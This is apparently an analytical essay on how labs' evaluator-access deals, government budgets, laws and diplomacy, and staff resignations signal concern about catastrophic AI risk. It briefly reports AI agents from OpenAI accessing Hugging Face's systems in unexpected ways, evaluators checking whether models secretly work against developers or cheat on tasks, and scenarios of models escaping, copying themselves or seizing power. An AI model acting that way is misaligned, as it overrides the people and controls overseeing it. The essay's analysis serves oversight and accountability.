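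METR's main finding was also not clearly bad for Anthropic. The report appeared two weeks before the company's shares began trading, and some investors would be pleased that its models were improving twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reached a more awkward conclusion after reading her colleagues' report. She wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own Responsible Scaling Policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Holden Karnofsky had described the pressure inside Anthropic to conclude that models hadn't crossed such thresholds. METR doesn't lose revenue when a model crosses one, so its staff are freer to point it out. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

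Inspectors can also compare a lab's public statements with its private reports. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. The public wording was accurate but left out most of this uncertainty. If Brinsa's account is right, the gap is small, but inspection revealed the kind of evidence that outsiders usually see only through a lawsuit.

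### OpenAI and its four assessors

OpenAI announced its arrangement on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations, each with a separate task, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. It will study training, testing and the models' use within the company.

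In a six-week pilot starting in early December, Transluce will check whether OpenAI's own tests can catch models that deceive people or cheat on their tasks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the conditions in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw reasoning and a large number of transcripts from past training runs. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides whether to grant any extra access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

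METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and it has preliminarily agreed to a second study of how well OpenAI monitors its models. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first study is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire is probably not afraid to upset OpenAI, but the relationship is still closer than the one the letter's first condition describes.

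| | The evaluators' letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Candid one-to-one conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved |
| Internal messages | The same systems as senior risk staff | Roughly the systems its own risk teams use | No access to Slack |
| Redactions | Temporary, for critical interests only | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public | Confidential or non-public information; assessors can explain the effect |
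| Scope | Models, incidents and the lab's practices | Models, incidents and practices, but not model design | A separate, limited question for each organisation |
| Duration | No set length | Began in October 2026 | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |

Transluce wrote that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a sharper critic, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and that an employee without Slack who could speak only to approved colleagues would hardly be an employee. Apollo's team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone outside the approved list who contacts them.

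Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction may protect OpenAI from misunderstandings and gossip, but it also means that an employee who wants to warn the public through Apollo needs either OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof.

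The ban on publishing results about internal models could be just as important. Mowshowitz notes that when METR added Anthropic's recent unreleased models to the data, the estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7 to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could have argued that progress, apart from one jump, hadn't accelerated. If OpenAI never releases its most worrying model, Transluce can tell the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee about it but not the public.

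OpenAI does better than Anthropic on some of the letter's conditions. It began with four organisations inside the company, while Anthropic has given full access to one. Transluce can take disagreements directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its complete, unredacted report. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI apart from computing power and equipment. It will also publish a list of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused, so a refusal will cause OpenAI some embarrassment.

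In response to the criticism, OpenAI said that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed to plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but points out that the announcement cites the voluntary White House accord that six companies signed in September, not Altman's pledge.

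ITPro took the reference to the accord as an admission that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act, whereas Mowshowitz thinks nobody was forcing it. The accord isn't enforceable, so OpenAI could have done less. But California was preparing to sue it that same day and every rival's promise was on record, so doing nothing would have hurt the company.

### The researchers OpenAI fired

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October later said they feared that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's talk of employee-like access had been "an awkward overpromise" and that auditors need real employee-level access rather than a specific job to do.

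The reason OpenAI dismissed them is disputed. If managers fired the three for pressing for more openness, that would be strong evidence that the managers cared more about controlling what outsiders learn than about finding faults. If the three were fired for breaking an ordinary rule, the dismissals would not be evidence about the company's concern for safety. The timing doesn't settle the question, because October was also when staff and managers had the most to argue about.

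Korbak may resent his former employer, but his criticism of the access terms doesn't depend on why he lost his job. Anyone can read Transluce's terms and see that they fall short of what Altman promised. Whatever caused the dismissals, they could still affect the assessments. Employees who believe their colleagues lost their jobs for helping evaluators will say less to the evaluators, even those on the approved list. The letter's fourth condition protects evaluators from retaliation but doesn't cover the staff who talk to them.

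### Why a refusal can mislead

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models, often before their release. It didn't get Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 or the models of 22 September 2026. The White House had reportedly asked for American testing first, so this may not show a retreat from outside inspection. A tally of which labs accept inspection would still count it as one, especially as the September models came ten days after Amodei's promise.

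If that report is right, the missing access is mainly evidence about the White House. Nearly any American lab would go along with such a request, whether or not it feared catastrophe, so its compliance is little evidence either way. A lab that was tired of British testers might also welcome the request. To find out, an observer could check whether the lab gives the British its models once the American tests are over, and whether it asked the White House to let both governments test at once.

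States may refuse inspection to protect their security, even if they don't intend to cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, uses this problem to explain why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, although both would save money. Each side needs to inspect the other to be sure that it is keeping the deal, but inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn where the country is weak and where to aim. A deal is possible only if some level of inspection would catch cheating without putting the inspected country in danger. Suppose inspectors need to see 70% of a country's military sites to detect cheating, but the country would be in danger if its enemy saw more than 50%. No level of inspection would work, so the two states will keep arming even if neither intends to cheat.

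After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and sent inspectors to check. Iraq obstructed them for years, and many governments concluded that it must be hiding weapons. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Saddam Hussein had other reasons to keep inspectors away from his palaces and security services. He feared that the United States would use what the inspectors saw to attack his regime, and American intelligence did use the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. He also wanted Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

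An observer in 1998 who thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq had weapons stockpiles should have learned little from its obstruction of inspectors. If Iraq would have obstructed them 90% of the time with stockpiles and 70% of the time without them, the probability would have risen only to 56%.

A lab's training methods are its equivalent of a state's sensitive sites. A lab that believes in the danger may guard them more closely than one that doesn't, because a leak would speed up every rival, including the reckless ones. Labs have an easier problem than states in one respect, because METR isn't Anthropic's rival and can't attack it. A lab can let evaluators look without letting them take anything away. OpenAI has them work in a secure environment on its premises, with rules on conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Transluce's staff will use OpenAI's devices. These arrangements allow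 a more thorough inspection at the same risk to the lab's secrets. A lab that refused inspection on such terms would have a much weaker excuse than Saddam had.

### Levels of access

Labs have let outsiders test their models for years at lower levels than this. OpenAI writes in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models before release since GPT-4. The GPT-5 tests covered deception, hacking and planning laboratory work, among other things. Outsiders learn what a model can do, but not necessarily how the lab trained it or what happens inside the company.

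A deeper kind of test covers models that a lab may never release. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside the labs. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, except where noted, the companies hadn't redacted anything important to its conclusions. The pilot took place months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the labs weren't responding to it. But four rivals with quite different public views on AI risk accepted the same terms, which suggests that a lab didn't need to be very worried to accept them.

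The next table again uses invented probabilities. It starts with an observer who thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab is seriously worried.

| What the lab accepts | Example | If worried | If not | New belief that it is worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a model before release | OpenAI since GPT-4 | 95% | 85% | 32% |
| Tests of internal models and their reasoning | Four labs in early 2026 | 85% | 60% | 38% |
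| On-site work with a set question and approved contacts | Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI | 70% | 45% | 40% |
| An employee's access with narrow redactions | METR at Anthropic | 50% | 20% | 52% |
| Evaluators who can halt a training run | None of the arrangements described here | 20% | 2% | 81% |

The estimate for Anthropic depends heavily on its share sale. If an unworried lab that was about to go public would have accepted METR's terms 40% of the time rather than 20%, the observer's belief would rise only to 35%, below the figure for OpenAI. The bottom row is different because a lab that let evaluators halt its training would give up control as well as secrecy, and an unworried lab could get most of the same benefits by conceding less. Most worried labs would refuse too, so a refusal lowers the estimate only to 26%.

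The length of access matters as much as its depth. According to Mother Jones, the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI had two days on site at first and six days in total. They had so much to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than their own. Six people with four months have time to follow up their own suspicions and to compare what different members of staff tell them, which makes them harder to mislead.

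The most revealing decision will come after an evaluator publishes findings that hurt the lab. An unworried lab that only wanted a reputation for openness would then let the agreement lapse or switch to a friendlier evaluator. If METR reported that Anthropic had broken its own policy, and customers left as a result, keeping the six researchers in the building would be a far greater sacrifice than admitting them was in October.

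## What do governments' budgets, laws and diplomacy reveal?

In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China all accepted that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. Observers can compare that statement with the budgets, laws and agreements each has made since. A government's conduct is harder to interpret than a lab's because its leaders, ministries and legislature often disagree, whereas in a lab the chief executive's beliefs usually matter most.

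### A state is not one mind

A government's decision can fail to reflect what most of its officials think, even if they all vote sincerely. Suppose three officials vote on whether to make AI testing compulsory, and each supports it only if she thinks both that the danger is serious and that tests would reduce it.

| Official | Is the danger serious? | Would tests help? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | For |
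| Second | Yes | No | Against |
| Third | No | Yes | Against |

In a government of three members, two think the danger is serious and two think tests would help, but a proposal for tests loses by two votes to one. An observer who concluded that the government wasn't worried would be wrong about most of its members.

No single belief about China explains all of the US government's actions on AI chip sales to the country. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 16 November the same department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Congress is considering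 a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips.

Secrecy hides more of the evidence. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the Pentagon can report some of its most sensitive weapons programmes to only a handful of members of Congress. They also warn that even an update to the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons might lead rivals to conclude that it knew of new AI capabilities, and to race harder. A worried government therefore has a reason to look calm, so a lack of visible alarm is weak evidence that officials aren't worried.

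Governments can also fear different dangers: misuse, loss of control, or falling behind a rival. A government that fears only falling behind will do many things that look like safety policy, such as guarding models against theft.

### The United States

Congress gave the US AI Safety Institute $10 million for 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and asked it to assess rival countries' models as well as American ones. That summer the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, for a total of up to 80 times the institute's 2024 funding. Generals want these tools now, so the contracts are evidence that the Pentagon thinks AI is powerful, but not of how dangerous it thinks AI is. The small testing budget is somewhat better evidence of low concern, because Congress could easily have given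 the institute ten times as much. But the labs pay for much of the testing themselves, and other agencies also study AI's use in weapons.

Washington's main decisions in 2026 address different dangers:

| Decision | Main danger it addresses | Would it reduce the risk of losing control? |
|---|---|---|
| June export order on Anthropic's models | Misuse by foreigners, falling behind | Barely, since the models could still run in the United States |
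| September accord with AI companies | Loss of control, misuse | Somewhat, if the companies carry it out |
| November limits on renting chips | Falling behind | Only by slowing Chinese developers |
| Refusal to slow development | Falling behind | No, and it may increase the risk |

The June order was brief. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* describes it as export controls that blocked foreign access, while InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report, says the government temporarily halted two Anthropic models for security reasons. Both could be right if Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from American ones. The order hurt a leading American company and came from an administration that dislikes regulating AI, so it is good evidence that some officials thought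 these models dangerous in the wrong hands. But it is poor evidence that they feared what the models might do on their own, because export controls do nothing to stop a model from escaping from a data centre in Virginia, which would be as dangerous as an escape abroad.

By September no lasting rule stopped American developers from selling their AI to Chinese customers. Officials may have decided that Anthropic's safeguards were good enough, or they may have given in to pressure from the company and its customers.

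On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the idea of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. On the same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

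CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also promised a process to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents accessed Hugging Face's systems in this way in July, so the accord addresses loss of control in a way that the export order doesn't.

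However, the administration gave up very little by signing. The accord has no penalties, and it came five weeks before the midterm elections, in which more than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Even a president who wasn't worried about AI would have had good reason to sign. Making the accord binding, which the White House was considering according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), would be stronger evidence of concern.

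In October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to coordinate federal policy, to make sure that America keeps leading the world in AI. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech report, adds that Trump doesn't share experts' fears of losing control of AI and says nobody can put the brakes on it.

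Trump's refusal to slow AI development fits what he says. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that in November he told a reporter he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". The earlier formula can be used to estimate an upper limit on the chance of extinction he believes in. Suppose slowing down would cost $2 trillion, and he values 340 million American lives at $10 million each, or $3,400 trillion in total. If he thought slowing down would halve the risk, refusing would make sense only if he put the chance of extinction below 2/(0.5 × 3,400), or about 0.12%. If he thought China would carry on, so that an American slowdown would remove only 1% of the risk, the limit would be about 6%.

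Trump does talk as if China would carry on. After his November meeting with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he repeated that whoever wins the AI race wins. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, so the best defence is for American labs to stay at the frontier. But the attack on Hugging Face came from American models, so either Bessent was counting only attacks by foreign enemies or he was leaving out an incident that didn't suit his argument.

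Washington took the same view to the G20, the group of the world's largest economies. On 2 September all its members backed the "Carolina Principles", a non-binding American text that recommends sector-by-sector rules, discourages new AI regulators and asks governments to weigh the downsides of delaying new products. Governments can still write new rules for problems that existing ones can't address, according to MeriTalk's *G20 Members Back Light-Touch Approach to AI Regulation*. An AI that escapes human control would be such a problem, because no sector's regulator is responsible for it. At the meeting, Nvidia's Jensen Huang urged governments to regulate "practical and actual harm" and not hypothetical harm. That advice works badly for extinction, because it would be too late to regulate once the harm was actual.

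Congress hasn't passed a law on catastrophic AI risk, and the administration has spent a year trying to override state AI laws. A December 2025 order set up a task force of government lawyers to challenge them in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy that would treat some state laws as overridden. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). These moves are better evidence of officials' views on regulation than on extinction risk, because the Colorado law mainly dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring.

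The next Congress will provide better evidence. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act with a Republican, is revising the bill. Her version would let stricter state laws stand and require audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Such audits would directly address loss of control, and a politician who cared only about beating China would have little reason to ask for them. Trahan may have to proceed without her Republican co-author, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

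### The United Kingdom

Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and founded the first national institute for testing advanced AI. The institute, UK AISI, has a budget of about £66 million a year, several times what Congress gave its American counterpart. In June 2025 the British government promised £1 billion, or about £200 million a year, to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. The institute therefore gets about a third as much as this one computing programme.

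Under the formula, even a small perceived risk would justify the testing budget. The Treasury values preventing a death at very roughly £2 million, which puts the value of preventing the deaths of the whole population at about £138 trillion. If UK AISI removed 0.1% of the risk of extinction, spending £66 million a year on it would be worthwhile at any annual risk above 0.05%. If ministers thought the annual risk was 1%, the same work would be worth £1.4 billion a year.

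Ministers may think the risk is far below 1%, or doubt that testing removes even 0.1% of it. But governments also rarely budget this way. For more than a decade before Covid-19, Britain's official list of national risks ranked pandemic influenza among the most serious, and the country was still badly prepared in 2020. Officials believed in that danger and underspent anyway, so a small budget for AI testing is weak evidence that a government doesn't believe in the risk.

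In July 2025, UK AISI and its partners started a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. The sum is small, but it is better evidence of fear of losing control than the same amount spent by a lab, because the British government does not sell chatbots, while a lab that funds such research may also be improving its product.

British law lags behind British spending. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but the government has not introduced the bill. As a result, UK AISI depends on labs to give it access voluntarily, and this autumn it did not get access to several American models. A government that feared these models would want the power to demand access. But a British law might drive away American labs, and ministers may think they can learn more from a cooperative company than from one they have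 to take to court.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that about 60 countries supported, including China. Their reasons were nearly opposite. The American vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the future. A British spokesman said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't adequately address harder questions about national security. The declaration did so little about catastrophic risk that Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. Judging governments by whether they signed would therefore be misleading, because it would group Britain with the United States and make China look more cautious than both.

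### The European Union

The EU has the strongest binding law of the four on the danger that the Bletchley text describes. Under its AI Act, companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since August 2025. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The official code of practice for complying names loss of control as one of four risks that companies must examine, along with biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

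The EU has also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which were due in August 2026, to December 2027, and its rules for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. Companies and several governments had complained that the technical standards weren't ready. The delay is evidence that the EU is worried about its companies' costs. It reveals almost nothing about how much the EU fears catastrophe, because it doesn't affect the duties on the most capable models.

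The EU's spending favours AI development over safety more than its law does. In 2025 its AI Office, which enforces the rules for the most capable models, invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with testing them, including for loss of control. That February the Commission had announced a €20 billion fund, partly private, for AI "gigafactories", huge data centres for training models. The gap exists partly because a data centre costs billions and a testing contract doesn't. It also reflects European leaders' fear of depending on American and Chinese AI. Europe has few frontier developers, so strict duties on the largest models fall mostly on foreign companies. A government that only wanted to protect local industry might have written a similar law, though it would probably not have included loss of control.

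At the G20 meeting in September, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, warned about a recent wave of attacks by uncontrolled models and called for close international coordination. The EU, Britain and China then backed principles that discourage new AI regulators, although the EU had already created one. Because governments with very different laws could all sign the text, their signatures are very weak evidence of what any of them believes.

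### China

Chinese leaders warn about loss of control more plainly than Trump does. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for both countries to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is a state newspaper's summary, but a framework that a Chinese standards committee published in 2024 already listed the danger that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and try to seize power from people.

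China's binding AI rules mostly address concerns other than catastrophic risk. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register. The assessment covers political content in great detail, but controlling what chatbots say about the Communist Party doesn't show that the government fears they will escape human control. The government also planned a comprehensive AI law, then dropped it from its 2025 legislative schedule. But officials already review every public model and could quickly add tests for dangerous capabilities without a new law, so the missing law is weaker evidence of unconcern than it would be in the United States.

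The spending figures are even less informative. China set up a 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) national fund for AI investment in January 2025, but no comparable figure for testing is public. A worried Chinese government might spend heavily on safety inside its ministries and universities without announcing it.

Beijing also suspects that Americans talk about danger to gain a competitive advantage. Shortly before the G20 meeting, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over AI, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its best models from China. Xi's call for human control could also serve China's interests, because the country that is behind loses least if everyone becomes more cautious. Chinese restraint would be better evidence of real concern about AI risk if it continued after China had caught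 up.

### What has come of the US-China dialogue

US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI in the days before Xi's September visit to Washington, where the leaders set up a formal dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *Urgent* (2026), a notice from China's state news agency Xinhua, gave November as the date of the next round. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing tests would help against both misuse and loss of control, without either side having to reveal how to build a better model.

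After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". This covers more kinds of force than the similar understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in 2024, which was about nuclear weapons. But VOA notes that the new agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would work or who would check it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. They also haven't said which actions count as major.

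By early December there were no public reports of a formal session since September, unless the governments count the presidents' talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes pledges of more AI cooperation but no major breakthrough, with the chip dispute unresolved. Officials may be meeting in private, as governments often do on military matters.

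So far neither side has had to give anything up for the dialogue, but using the incident channel could change that. If a Chinese lab lost control of a model and Beijing told Washington within hours, it would be admitting a failure to its main rival and perhaps revealing how advanced the model was. Washington would face the same disadvantages if it warned Beijing about a break-in like July's. A government that feared only misuse or falling behind would keep quiet, so the first honest report would be much better evidence that a government fears losing control of AI than anything the presidents have said.

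### How could a state show restraint?

Patell and Guest examine how a country could convince its rivals that it won't use advanced AI to destroy them. By restraint they mean that the United States would not threaten another country's survival, even if AI gave it a "decisive strategic advantage", the power to get its way in every field and keep that position indefinitely. They don't mean slowing AI down. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible. But if China or Russia expected the United States to gain one, it might attack first, and a credible promise of restraint could prevent that war.

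Promises are hard to believe here for two reasons. A penalty that matters to America today might be trivial to an America that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Intentions also change, because voters replace leaders and power changes the people who hold it.

Patell and Guest adapt Fearon's signalling model, in which one side doesn't know the other's intentions. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each side would lose 20 in a preventive war, an aggressive America would gain 100 by dominating its rival, and a restrained America would gain nothing. If the penalty for breaking a public promise were 30, an aggressive America would make the promise, break it once it was strong enough, and still come out 70 ahead. The promise works only if the penalty is at least 100. Both kinds of America would then keep it, so the rival would be safe without learning which kind it faced.

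Spending money up front is an even worse signal of restraint. A restrained America would pay up to 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 120, because it would also be buying the chance to dominate. In Spence's example, education distinguished able workers because they found it easier to get than others did. Here the dishonest sender is willing to pay more, so a large payment doesn't show that America is restrained.

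Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make aggression costly or impossible:

| Measure | How it would reassure a rival | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models are trained to follow | Models would refuse to help with an attack | Developers can't yet make models obey reliably, and rivals couldn't easily check |
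| Build limits into AI chips | Models couldn't gain certain dangerous skills | The technology may take several years, and ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
| Make the president consult Congress before a first strike | Breaking the promise would cost more at home | A 2014 bill covered only fighting that would last over a week, and an AI attack might be quicker |
| Keep American AI chips in another country | America could use them remotely but would lose them if it attacked | America might seize them back |
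| Build weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks | They couldn't start a war | Either side might trick the sensors |
| Shut down key American systems automatically after an American first strike | Aggression would punish itself | An enemy might fake the trigger |

The last three are speculative, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today. They suggest combining several of the milder measures, since none would be enough alone.

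Patell and Guest answer two objections to the whole idea. The first is that companies, not the government, are building advanced AI. They reply that the government already buys from these companies and may move closer to them, and that rivals might assume close ties anyway. For example, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. The second is that America shouldn't make concessions to its adversaries. Patell and Guest reply that avoiding a ruinous war is in America's own interest, and that during the Cold War the country sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

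The hardest objection is that no promise could reassure a rival that was certain America would gain the advantage and use it. Patell and Guest concede that reassuring such a rival would be very difficult, but they think real governments are much less certain. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if America dominated it and 20 in a preventive war, so it attacks if it thinks the chance of domination is above 20%. It sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that America would get it first and an 80% chance that America would then use it. The combined chance is 24%, so the rival attacks. If modest measures cut the chance that America would use the advantage from 80% to 60%, the combined chance falls to 18% and the rival does not attack.

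By these standards, the Shenzhen understanding on military AI is close to cheap talk, although Patell and Guest think regular meetings can help show that a country's aims haven't changed. The United States has sent mixed messages since September. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in warfare, but Congress hasn't passed it. If it did, a president who let AI launch a major attack would probably be breaking American law as well as his word to Xi, and the law would also bind the next president.

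## What do people inside the labs do with their own jobs and money?

A government's decision combines the views of many officials, but an employee of a frontier lab decides alone whether to stay, and she loses salary and shares if she leaves. Her loss still can't be converted into an estimate of the risk with the formula p ≥ C/(eL). The lab will usually replace her, so her leaving removes almost none of the danger, and she may quit because she thinks the work is wrong or hopes the publicity will change something. An expensive resignation can show that she means what she says, because few people who weren't worried would give up that much money to say the same thing.

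### Resignations since 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022, took the clearest financial risk. He quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AI as capable as people. OpenAI then asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose shares that made up 85% of his family's net worth. The terms became public a month later, and OpenAI dropped them and said it wouldn't take anyone's shares. His choice is still evidence of what he believed, because he made it before the company backed down.

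OpenAI had used these terms since at least 2019. Some former employees who said nothing about safety in those years may have been protecting most of their savings, so their silence is weak evidence that they were content.

| Who left | Lab and date | What they gave up | What they said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Risked most of his family's wealth to stay free to speak | He no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly |
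| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | A senior post, though he soon joined Anthropic | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | His job; he planned to study poetry | "The world is in peril", but he gave no specific reason for leaving |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Her job | She objected to advertising in ChatGPT |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | His job; he joined METR | Labs are racing to build machines much smarter than people, and "we may not survive this" |
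| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | All his Anthropic shares | The labs are "gambling with our lives" |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, around the end of September 2026 | His job | OpenAI's culture is too hasty for the technology |

Only Kokotajlo and Coxon are known to have put their shares at risk. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, as did John Schulman, one of eight other people Fortune (2024) lists as having left OpenAI. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024 and at more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading, so a researcher who made that move may have become much richer. Nobody could have counted on that gain in 2024. Even so, moving to a rival shows distrust of one lab rather than a refusal to build the technology.

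People also leave for reasons unrelated to extinction. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Hitzig left over advertising. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind over military uses that could include "killer drones", according to Down To Earth, although he has also said that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. In the letter, as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, Sharma complains only about how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions".

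Ordinary turnover is high too. The senior people who left OpenAI in 2026 include its chief revenue officer, chief operating officer and marketing chief, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* If OpenAI has about 200 safety staff and 15% of any group leaves each year, 30 of them would leave even if nobody was alarmed. We therefore can't infer much from the number of people leaving safety teams without knowing the rate for everyone else.

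Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model releases. He wrote in an Atlantic essay that he could have stayed and fought to change the company, but that the pace of work made this nearly impossible (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

One commenter, quoted in 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), wanted everyone who resigns on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have cashed out. That would be useful, because someone who has already made a fortune gives up less by leaving, so their resignation is weaker evidence of their beliefs. But a rich former employee also has less reason to hide what they think, which makes their account of the lab somewhat more believable.

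### Jacob Coxon

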